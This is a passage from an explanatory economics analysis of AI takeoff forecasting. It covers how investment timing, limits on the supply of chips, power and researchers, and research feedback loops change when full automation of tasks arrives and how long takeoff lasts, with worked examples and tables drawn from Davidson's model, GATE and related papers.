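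An AI researcher also needs chips for its experiments. In the split that AI 2027 forecasts, experiments use 3.5 to 7 times as much computing power as running the AI researchers does. If a company kept to that ratio, it would have to take 4.5 to 8 chips from customers for every chip it added to run AI researchers. It could need fewer chips if its agents chose experiments more carefully, or if it assigned them to work that needs few experiments, such as debugging.

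Progress in AI makes agents more valuable to customers as well as to research, so companies won't necessarily shift more agents into research as they improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. If narrow capabilities improve faster, an agent's research becomes more valuable while customers pay much the same as before, so a company has reason to use more of its agents for its own research. Takeoff in AI research could then speed up while sales show little change. If broad capabilities improve faster, customers will outbid the research department for many of the chips.

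A company may also limit its use of new models in research because of safety concerns. During the waiting period that Anthropic has promised, it can earn money from a new frontier model but can't use it to help build more capable ones. Anthropic wants the law to require a longer delay, which would favour sales over research for more of each model's life.

OpenAI's figures suggest that it has moved a lot of AI labour into research. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%. AI coding could still be a minor expense if the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, or a major one if it rose from 0.2% to 20%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any company's research spending goes to running AI,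 and assume that it is probably still small compared with salaries and experiments.

They explain why this number would be so useful. If a company applies the equal-returns condition to staff, experiments and AI agents, and doubling all three would double its research effort, then:

% rise in research effort from 1% more of an input = that input's share of research spending

If running agents took 5% of the budget, 1% more agent computing would raise research effort by 0.05%. Outsiders could therefore infer from a company's accounts how much it thinks its agents contribute. The inference is less reliable when agent use is growing as fast as it did at OpenAI, because the company may still be far from the best mix. Accounts also record chips at their purchase price, which understates the cost of computing relative to salaries when customers are waiting for capacity.

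A tentative calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI is not yet useful enough in research to keep its own progress accelerating. They have not modelled companies' decisions to automate research, but list this among the next steps for their work. It would involve working out which research tasks companies will choose to automate as AI improves, and how those choices change what better AI adds to research.

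## How limits on chips, power and researchers weaken the effect of spending

A company can have the money for more chips and researchers and still be unable to get them. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that after wake-up, supply will limit investment far more than willingness to pay. He therefore estimates how fast the world could make chips and train researchers, and says little about what buyers would offer. If he is right, a better account of incentives would barely change the forecast. Even if investors wanted to spend five times as much as he assumed, factories would still make roughly the same number of chips.

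His example is a buyer who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, had data-centre revenue of only about $10 billion that year, so there were not enough chips to buy. To spend the full amount, the buyer would have had to take other kinds of chip that are much worse for AI. Spending $100 billion on AI researchers would have been similarly difficult, because the field was small and it takes years to attract and train good people.

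Davidson accepts in a footnote that demand still matters somewhat, since higher pay draws people away from other well-paid work. But he expects this effect to shrink as spending rises, because training takes time and few people know enough to train others.

### What a doubling of spending buys

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by 1%. If spending on some input grows, part of the increase buys more of the input and the rest only raises its price:

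price increase (as a multiple) = spending increase^(1 ÷ (1 + elasticity))

quantity increase (as a multiple) = price increase^elasticity

Suppose that spending on AI chips doubles and the price elasticity of chip supply is 0.5. The price rises to 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59 times its old level, and buyers get 1.59^0.5 = 1.26 times as many chips, an increase of 26%.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in quantity when spending doubles | Rise in price |
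|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

A forecast that counts dollars can therefore overstate progress. Suppose that spending on training doubles every year, which appears to add 0.3 orders of magnitude of growth a year, and that better software and chips add another 0.3. Crossing Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would then take 6.7 years. But if the elasticity is 0.5, the extra spending adds only 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, and crossing the gap takes ten years.

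Forecasters make this error when they project computing per dollar from engineering trends and forget that scarcity raises prices. Using the prices that buyers will actually pay avoids the error. Davidson's growth rates leave out price rises, but he says he is unsure whether this distorts his forecast of the world's total computing power.

### The cost of expanding quickly

Economists represent the difficulty of growing fast with an adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding capacity quickly instead of slowly. *GATE* applies one to computing hardware:

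money spent = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × N ÷ Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock of computing power, N is the amount added during the year, and H is the computing power that a dollar buys at the normal price. The constant a sets the size of the adjustment cost, and χ (chi) sets how steeply it rises. When N is small compared with Q, the formula gives N ÷ H, which is the normal price of the added computing power. The last unit added costs (1 + a × N ÷ Q)^(χ − 1) times the normal price.

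Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2 because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start producing and relies on specialised equipment whose suppliers can't quickly make more. If χ is 3 and a is 1, values chosen here for illustration, a planner who doubles the stock of chips within a year pays four times the normal price for the last chip.

This gives the planner a reason to spread purchases out. Suppose the world has computing hardware worth $500 billion and the planner wants to add $1 trillion worth, measured at normal prices. The table ignores wear and improvements in chips.

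| Time taken, with equal additions each year | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| One year | 4,333 |
| Two years | 1,958 |
| Four years | 1,359 |

Finishing in one year instead of two costs about $2.4 trillion more and only lets the planner use half the new chips a year earlier. The extra spending would be worthwhile only if computing power were extraordinarily valuable in that year.

The formula only roughly represents real supply limits. It includes no delays, so the planner can have any number of chips this year at a high enough price. It also ties the cost to the stock of computing power rather than the number of factories, so nobody can prepare for a boom by building factories early. Finally, it treats the extra cost as lost to the economy, though in reality much of it is profit for chip makers. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs in the year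 to January 2025, which gave it and its potential rivals both the money and a reason to expand.

### Chips and memory

The purchase that Davidson considered impossible soon became possible. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. The total revenue of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, grew much less, from about $76 billion in 2022 to $90 billion in 2024. The extra AI chips came largely from switching production away from other chips, and part of Nvidia's revenue growth came from higher prices.

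Switching does not remove every bottleneck. AI processors need an extra manufacturing step, advanced packaging, to join them to their memory. In 2024 TSMC said it was more than doubling its capacity for this step within the year and still could not meet demand. The supply of skilled staff may be even slower to expand. Davidson notes that TSMC's revenue grew by 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 while its workforce grew by about 8%, and he doubts that a company could keep increasing output by 30% a year without hiring faster than TSMC did.

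When demand for memory chips outruns supply, prices can rise much faster than output. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron expected the industry's shipments of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, to grow by about 20% in 2026. Soon afterwards, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55% to 60% in the first quarter. If prices doubled over the year and output grew by 20%, the elasticity of supply would appear to be about 0.26. That figure would be too high, because manufacturers would have increased output somewhat even at the old price.

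AI processors also use high-bandwidth memory, which Micron estimates takes about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch to making it, total memory output falls, and buyers of phones and computers pay more.

### Electricity and grid connections

The wait for electricity is usually a bigger obstacle than its price. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about $700 million of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that building such a centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, which is at least $10 billion a year when spread over five years. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the yearly cost by less than 7%, so AI companies can afford to outbid almost anyone.

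Companies can bid more for electricity, but new power stations often take years to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years for those completed in the early 2000s. Many of these projects were solar and wind farms, and data centres apply for their connections separately, but power projects and data centres may need the same new lines and transformers. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in had replaced the shortage of chips as his company's main problem.

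PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. For the year starting in June 2027 it reached a cap of $333, and PJM still secured 6.6 gigawatts less than its target. Data centres don't account for the whole increase, since plant closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed. Still, a more than tenfold rise in price did not bring in enough new supply within three years.

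Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from gas, but they then have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, said in December 2025 that it had sold nearly all its turbine production through 2028. Smaller engines, batteries and second-hand turbines are easier to get, which is one reason power shortages have delayed many data centres without stopping the growth in computing.

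### Researchers and their pay

The number of AI researchers has grown quickly, but the amount of talent this added is hard to estimate. Davidson cites estimates, based on paper authorship, that research effort grew from 2012 to 2020 by about 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. He suspects these figures are too high, partly because many of the new authors were young and the estimates adjust poorly for experience.

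Scientists can also change fields when they have a strong reason. According to Davidson, the number of papers on Covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. This growth made him more optimistic about how fast a field can expand, although he doubts the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the specialists.

AI companies have offered very high pay to compete for a small group of experienced people, but hiring a researcher from a rival doesn't increase the total number of AI researchers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Such offers can make sense for a company that has billions of dollars' worth of chips to use well.

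The best-known evidence on this problem is Goolsbee's 1998 study, which found that part of government research funding goes into higher pay. This matters because salaries make up most research spending. In his American wage data, pay rose most in fields connected with defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Virginia Postrel's column *Rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise.

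Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research these policies produce may be 30% to 50% too high. A programme estimated to produce $150 million of additional research, for example, might produce only $100 million. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

His percentages don't carry over directly to AI, because leading AI companies spend much of their research budgets on computing. But chip prices can rise in the same way. In another 1998 paper, *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, Goolsbee found that a 10% tax credit for buying equipment raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%. The effect lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs, which AI chips also have.

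### Supply as the result of earlier investment

All this evidence supports Davidson's argument for periods of a year or two. The argument is weaker over longer periods, because supply depends on factories, power stations and university departments, and people build those according to the demand they expect.

Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build, the elasticity of supply is 0.5, and spending on chips doubles in 2030. If the doubling surprises manufacturers, buyers get 26% more chips, as before. If manufacturers partly anticipated it in 2027 and built 50% more capacity, buyers get 65% more chips and the price rises by only 21%. Spending is the same in both cases, but the results differ because manufacturers had different expectations three years earlier. A model of supply alone has to take those expectations as given.

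TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, described this decision in January 2026, when the company planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. He said the money would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, since TSMC was building for 2028 and 2029. He also said he was nervous about spending so much and had asked TSMC's customers and their customers whether the demand was real. A manufacturer risks losing sales if it builds too little and being left with idle factories that cost tens of billions of dollars if it builds too much.

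Manufacturers have good reason to fear building too much capacity. After memory prices collapsed in 2022, the major South Korean producer SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Cuts like this left the industry with less capacity when AI demand surged, which contributed to the later memory shortage. Gas turbine makers expanded for a boom in American gas power around 2000 and suffered when orders collapsed, which helps explain why they have recently added capacity cautiously despite full order books.

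The supply of researchers also depends on earlier decisions. Romer (2001) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that the United States had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them, and that the way higher education was organised limited how far universities responded. North American universities awarded only about 2,000 doctorates in computer science a year in the early 2020s, and a doctorate usually takes at least five years. Spending on training can therefore add more researchers than spending on salaries, but only in forecasts that cover enough years for the new students to graduate.

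A takeoff model could include these decisions by giving chip makers, power companies and universities their own expectations and a delay for each kind of investment. The delays are easier to estimate than the expectations. The model would also have to allow for steps that money can't shorten. Davidson lists it as an open question whether chip production includes any such steps, for example growing a crystal over several months.

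His objection largely holds for forecasts of one or two years, where orders already placed for factories and turbines are a better guide than investors' enthusiasm. It is weak for forecasts of five years or more, because companies will have had time to respond to high prices by building new capacity. A takeoff of about three years, Davidson's median forecast, falls between the two. A factory ordered at the start would open near the end, so most of the chips available during takeoff would come from factories that companies decided to build before it began. Researchers may become less scarce before chips and electricity do, because AI will be able to do more of their work, and chips and electricity would then limit progress even more.

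The objection also applies only to increases in spending. Scarce chips prevent investors from buying more than factories can make, but investors can still buy less. If AI companies lose their funding, orders can fall within months, and Davidson's supply-based growth rates would then be too high even over a short period.

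## How chosen investment changes predicted takeoff speed

An investor who foresees how valuable AI will become spends money before takeoff begins, while one who waits for proof spends most of it afterwards. This timing affects how long takeoff lasts because companies can increase the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run only up to a ceiling.

### Early and late investors

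In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates that human investment alone raises effective compute in the largest run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share can still rise, and by about 0.4 afterwards, when growth comes only from software, hardware and worldwide chip spending. The rising share therefore adds about 0.3 a year. If "room" means the number of orders of magnitude by which the share can still rise when takeoff begins, his gap of four orders of magnitude gives:

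takeoff length = the longer of 4 ÷ 0.7 and (4 − room) ÷ 0.4

The table uses this formula to show how the same room to raise the share affects the date of full automation. In this illustration, which is not a forecast, AI needs three more orders of magnitude of effective compute before it can automate 20% of tasks, companies can raise the share by two orders of magnitude from today's level, and AI doesn't help with research.

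| Room left when takeoff begins (orders of magnitude) | Years until 20% | Takeoff length (years) | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (early investors) | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 (late investors) | 7.5 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

Investing early brings the start of takeoff (the 20% milestone) forward by five years, but full automation by less than one. Using a larger share of the chips contributes equally to full automation whether companies do it early or late, so doing it early mostly brings forward the 20% milestone. Late investors reach full automation slightly later only because they could still increase their share by about 0.3 orders of magnitude when AI can do everything.

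Late investors could also react much faster than Davidson assumes. If they raised the share by two orders of magnitude in the first year of takeoff, takeoff would last five years instead of 5.7. It couldn't be any shorter, because the other two orders of magnitude would still come at 0.4 a year, but AI would cross more than half the gap in that first year. Two takeoffs of similar length can therefore give governments very different amounts of warning.

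The effect is largest when the gap is small. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last five years if early investors had used up all the room to enlarge the biggest run, but less than three if they had left it. Davidson's repeated simulations show the same pattern. The middle 80% of his results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, and he attributes the takeoffs of less than a year mostly to small gaps combined with plenty of room to enlarge the biggest run. Some of these fast takeoffs would be slower if investors had more foresight than he assumed.

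However, Davidson points out that if fully capable AI is easy to build, takeoff begins soon, when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips. Even investors who had correctly guessed that it was easy might not have had time to increase that share much.

Foresight can also shorten takeoff, because early money pays for research and chip factories as well as bigger training runs. Suppose early investors raise growth from software, hardware and worldwide chip spending to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and keep it there. AI then reaches 20% after two years and 100% after ten, so takeoff lasts eight years. That is two years shorter than in the first row of the table, though still longer than with late investors, and full automation arrives 2.5 years sooner than in the first row. This requires growth to stay faster during takeoff. If investors build many factories beforehand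 and then stop adding to them, takeoff starts sooner but doesn't get shorter.

### When growth feeds itself

The illustration takes growth rates as given, but AI that helps with research makes software improve faster, and revenue from AI pays for more chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) examine these feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They use a semi-endogenous growth model with several technologies, in which progress in one can help research in another, to study when the loops alone make growth accelerate.

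It is possible to derive their condition for just two quantities, software efficiency and the stock of chips. Four numbers describe how these affect each other:

- a is the percentage by which yearly software progress rises when software becomes 1% more efficient.
- b is the percentage by which it rises when there are 1% more chips.
- c is the percentage by which yearly additions to the chip stock rise when software becomes 1% more efficient.
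- d is the percentage by which they rise when there are 1% more chips.

Software can grow at a steady percentage rate only if its yearly progress grows at that same rate. The same goes for chips. With g again standing for a growth rate:

g(software) = a × g(software) + b × g(chips)

g(chips) = c × g(software) + d × g(chips)

Moving each quantity's own growth to the left-hand side gives:

g(software) = b ÷ (1 − a) × g(chips)

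g(chips) = c ÷ (1 − d) × g(software)

Faster growth in chips therefore speeds up software, which in turn speeds up chips. One trip round this loop multiplies growth by:

b × c ÷ ((1 − a) × (1 − d))

If the result is above one, each round of economic growth makes the next one faster. If it is below one, growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, keeps increasing.

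The parameter a represents the technological loop. It combines two opposing effects, since better AI does more research but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If a is above one, software accelerates without any new chips. The parameters c and d represent the economic loop. Better AI and more chips raise output, and people spend part of the extra output on chips.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.5, c is 0.6 and d is 0.4. Software can't sustain its own growth because a is below one. But growth still accelerates, because each pass through the economic loop multiplies it by 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 1.25.

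When there are more than two quantities, Davidson and his co-authors put all the responses in a matrix, a square table of numbers, and find its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the working paper finds fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

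Investors choose what share of output to spend on chips. If this share is constant, its size doesn't affect a, b, c or d, because these numbers compare percentages. An economy that spends 20% of its output on chips grows faster for a while than one that spends 2%, but if the four numbers are the same in both, they are on the same side of the threshold. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI, they fix the shares by assuming that each kind of capital accumulates in proportion to output.

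If investors choose what share of output to invest, they can speed up growth by raising the share, but only temporarily because nobody can invest more than 100% of output. A falling share can stop acceleration altogether. Suppose AI companies keep less of the value they create as AI improves, and investors therefore cut the share by 0.2% for each 1% improvement in software. In the example, c falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the loop multiplies growth by only 0.83, so growth fades even though the technology is the same as before.

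### How strong the research loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated the technological loop for AI research. They call growth "self-sustaining" if AI progress accelerates with no increase in computing power or human staff, and derive this condition:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software > 1

The return to research is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The researchers set it at one because software efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Based on past AI models, each doubling of effective compute seems to add about 4.5 points to the index.

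With these values, the loop sustains itself if every doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. Since a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

No experiment has measured how much research effort a point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. They think this estimate is too high, because people overrate their own productivity and because research also needs computing power, which faster engineers don't supply.

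The calculation could also err in the other direction. If almost the whole gain came with the last eight points, each was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was also twofold instead of fourfold, each was worth only about 9%. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, while Cunningham and colleagues use a different model's score. They expect the value of a point to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining growth in the near future.

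The threshold itself depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table keeps their other values fixed.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, so the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on an uncertain measure of past progress as well as on the survey.

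One experiment suggests that spending more on AI agents that do research soon brings little benefit. METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found some cheap improvements, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, whereas spending on human researchers kept producing gains. The published curve comes from a single run on one task, and better agents may get further before their progress levels off.

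### How the loop multiplies investment

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself still makes investment more effective. If human researchers and chips for research grow at a steady rate, and chips for training stay fixed, then in the long run:

growth of software = return to research × growth of researchers and chips ÷ (1 − loop strength)

Loop strength is the product of the three terms in the condition.

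| Loop strength | Growth of software for each 1% growth in researchers and chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.28 (AI doubled productivity over 16 points) | 1.4% |
| 0.56 (AI quadrupled it) | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

This multiplier makes errors about investment more serious as AI becomes better at research. If a forecaster overestimates the growth of researchers and chips by ten percentage points a year, their forecast of software growth will be ten points too high without a loop, but 23 points too high with a loop strength of 0.56. Once the loop strength passes one, progress can accelerate even if investment stops growing, so the formula no longer applies.

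Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that includes money. Leaving out data, it is a sum of three loops:

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

The research loop is the one just described. In the training loop, better AI brings in money for larger training runs, which produce better AI directly. In the experiment loop, the money buys computing power for experiments and AI researchers, which improves software. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated this sum. They began with the research loop because it is simpler and they expect the money loops to be slower. A company can start using new software within days but may wait years for a data centre. The full condition also needs five more numbers, and they have an estimate for one of them, the response of capability to training compute.

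A rough calculation from their other figures suggests that if computing makes up two-thirds of research costs and the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the sum reaches one when each point on the index raises the computing budget by about 4%. If the loop's strength is 0.28, the required rise is about 7% per point. Their figures for software and training compute imply a gain of about 17 points a year, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, so revenue has grown by about 6.5% per point.

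That is close enough to the threshold to take the money loops seriously, but it is not evidence that the sum has passed one. Revenue also rose because customers learned about AI and found uses for it, which would have happened to some extent without better models. Chip scarcity also weakens the loops. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, a 1% increase in spending buys only about a third of a percent more chips, and the budget would have to rise by 12% to 20% per point.

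Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting all the money that better AI brings in, including new investment, because AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Investors' forecasts of takeoff then become part of the feedback loop between AI progress and funding. If investors see a new model and conclude that takeoff is near, they may pay for more chips, which would speed it up. If they are disappointed, the budget can shrink even though the model is better than the last one.

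### An explosion without new chips

Chan and colleagues study the opposite extreme, in which progress accelerates while computing power stays roughly constant. The group has more than 20 researchers, including Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Their calculation starts once AI has automated all AI research, and it leaves out limits on computing power and data.

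They use a form of the usual research equation:

software progress per year = constant × software^(1 − β) × AI researchers^λ

Here β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Substituting this in gives:

growth rate of software = constant × software^(λ − β)

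Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software improves about 500-fold in 17 months, and by then progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

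The estimates behind this result are uncertain. Growth accelerates only if λ ÷ β is above one, and in two of the three fields the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90% likely extends well below one. The average λ of 1.40 is also surprising, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, while most growth models set λ below one. If both λ and β were half as large, their ratio would be the same, so growth would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

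The equation predicts infinitely good software after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at this point, since some problems have to be solved in order and chips have a limited speed. The first doubling may take less than 4.5 months, however. They estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers on its existing chips, hundreds of times the number of people it employs now.

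If this model is right, investors influence the explosion mainly before it begins, by deciding how many chips exist by then and how soon AI can do all the research. Once it begins, the company that owns the chips decides whether to use them to run AI researchers or to serve customers. It doesn't need new investors unless it runs short of cash.

Investment would matter much more if experiments have to grow along with training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, in that case, limited evidence suggests software alone couldn't produce an explosion. AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on, and progress would depend on how quickly companies could finance and build more computing capacity. But experiments may not need to grow so much, because researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

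Some software improvements also work only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = (the smaller of software quality and computing power) × computing power

If software quality and computing power are both 10, capability is 100. Improving only the software leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. However, developers may have found so many methods for large runs because they expected more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that improve small runs. Past research is therefore an imperfect guide to what researchers would discover with fixed computing power.

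*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also holds computing power and human staff fixed, but lets a developer choose which research tasks to give to each. It estimates that doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to keep progress going. Capability gains are well above the level needed. When its author, Karthik Tadepalli, varied the inputs at random, an explosion occurred in 49% of the trials. He warns that this figure isn't a probability, because the data are too poor and describe past AI development.

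Knowing how fast efficiency is really improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. An investor judging whether a company can keep improving with the chips it has would learn more from its rate of efficiency improvement than from its revenue.

### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE compared

The two main takeoff models, Davidson's and GATE, differ in more than their treatment of investment, so their results aren't directly comparable. Davidson measures takeoff in years, while GATE's best-known results are growth rates and levels of investment. The increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% is easier to compare. It is about 5.2 orders of magnitude by GATE's default formula and four by Davidson's best guess, but Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, while GATE includes physical ones.

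| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between 20% and 100% (orders of magnitude) | 4 | 5.2 |
| Tasks covered | cognitive | cognitive and physical |
| Years to cross the gap at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | 8 | 10.5 |
| Years to cross it at 0.8 orders of magnitude a year | 5 | 6.6 |
| Who sets investment | the modeller | a social planner |
| Ceiling on AI investment | 1% of world output for the largest run | total output |

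The speeds in the table are for comparison, and 0.8 is the average implied by Davidson's best-guess takeoff of five years. At equal speeds, the gap alone would make takeoff about 30% longer in GATE. For GATE to give a shorter takeoff, its planner would have to increase effective compute faster than it grows in the Full Takeoff Model.

GATE's planner clearly invests early, which leaves little room for AI investment to surge during takeoff. With default settings, it invests about a quarter of world output in AI in the first year. Even if households then stopped consuming altogether, that share could rise only about fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest training run starts in 2022 at about $10 million, or one ten-millionth of world output, and can grow by five orders of magnitude, to 1% of world output. The two shares cover different spending,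 so they are not directly comparable.

Growth during takeoff in GATE therefore has to come mainly from rising output, better chips and better software. This growth could still be fast, because the planner invests heavily in research, and automation raises output. A planner with perfect foresight would almost certainly bring full automation sooner than Davidson's investment rule would, but could make takeoff either longer or shorter. To find out which, someone would have to run the same technical assumptions with both investment rules and compare the years from 20% to 100% automation.

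In the Full Takeoff Model, feedback from AI automating research and other work shortens Davidson's best-guess takeoff by seven years. Timing has a smaller effect in the illustration, where increasing the room from zero to two orders of magnitude makes a difference of about four years. The two effects also interact, because early investors bring useful AI forward and so give it longer to help with the remaining research. This would offset part of the lengthening in the illustration.

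### Likely effects on arrival and length

In the table below, "simulated" means that somebody ran a takeoff model and reported the effect, and "argued" means that the direction of the effect follows from reasoning alone. The worked examples use simple arithmetic with assumed growth rates.

| Mechanism | Arrival of full automation | Takeoff length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors enlarge the biggest training runs early | slightly sooner | longer | worked example |
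| Investors wait until takeoff begins | slightly later | shorter, with a faster start | worked example; simulations link spare room to short takeoffs |
| Early money builds factories and pays for research | sooner | shorter if growth stays faster | worked example |
| AI automates research and other work | sooner | shorter, about 5 years instead of 12 | simulated |
| Better AI attracts money for more chips | sooner | shorter | condition derived, strength not estimated; length argued |
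| Software improves itself on a fixed stock of chips | sooner | shorter | calculated after full automation of research; effect on takeoff argued |
| A social planner chooses investment | sooner | unclear | spending simulated; arrival and length argued |
| Companies capture little of the value | later | longer if the share stays low | argued |
| Investors' doubts disappear as AI improves | later | shorter | argued |
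| Rivals compete to be first | sooner | shorter if rivalry grows during takeoff | argued |
| Chips, power and researchers are scarce | later | longer if shortages last through takeoff | worked example for length; arrival argued |
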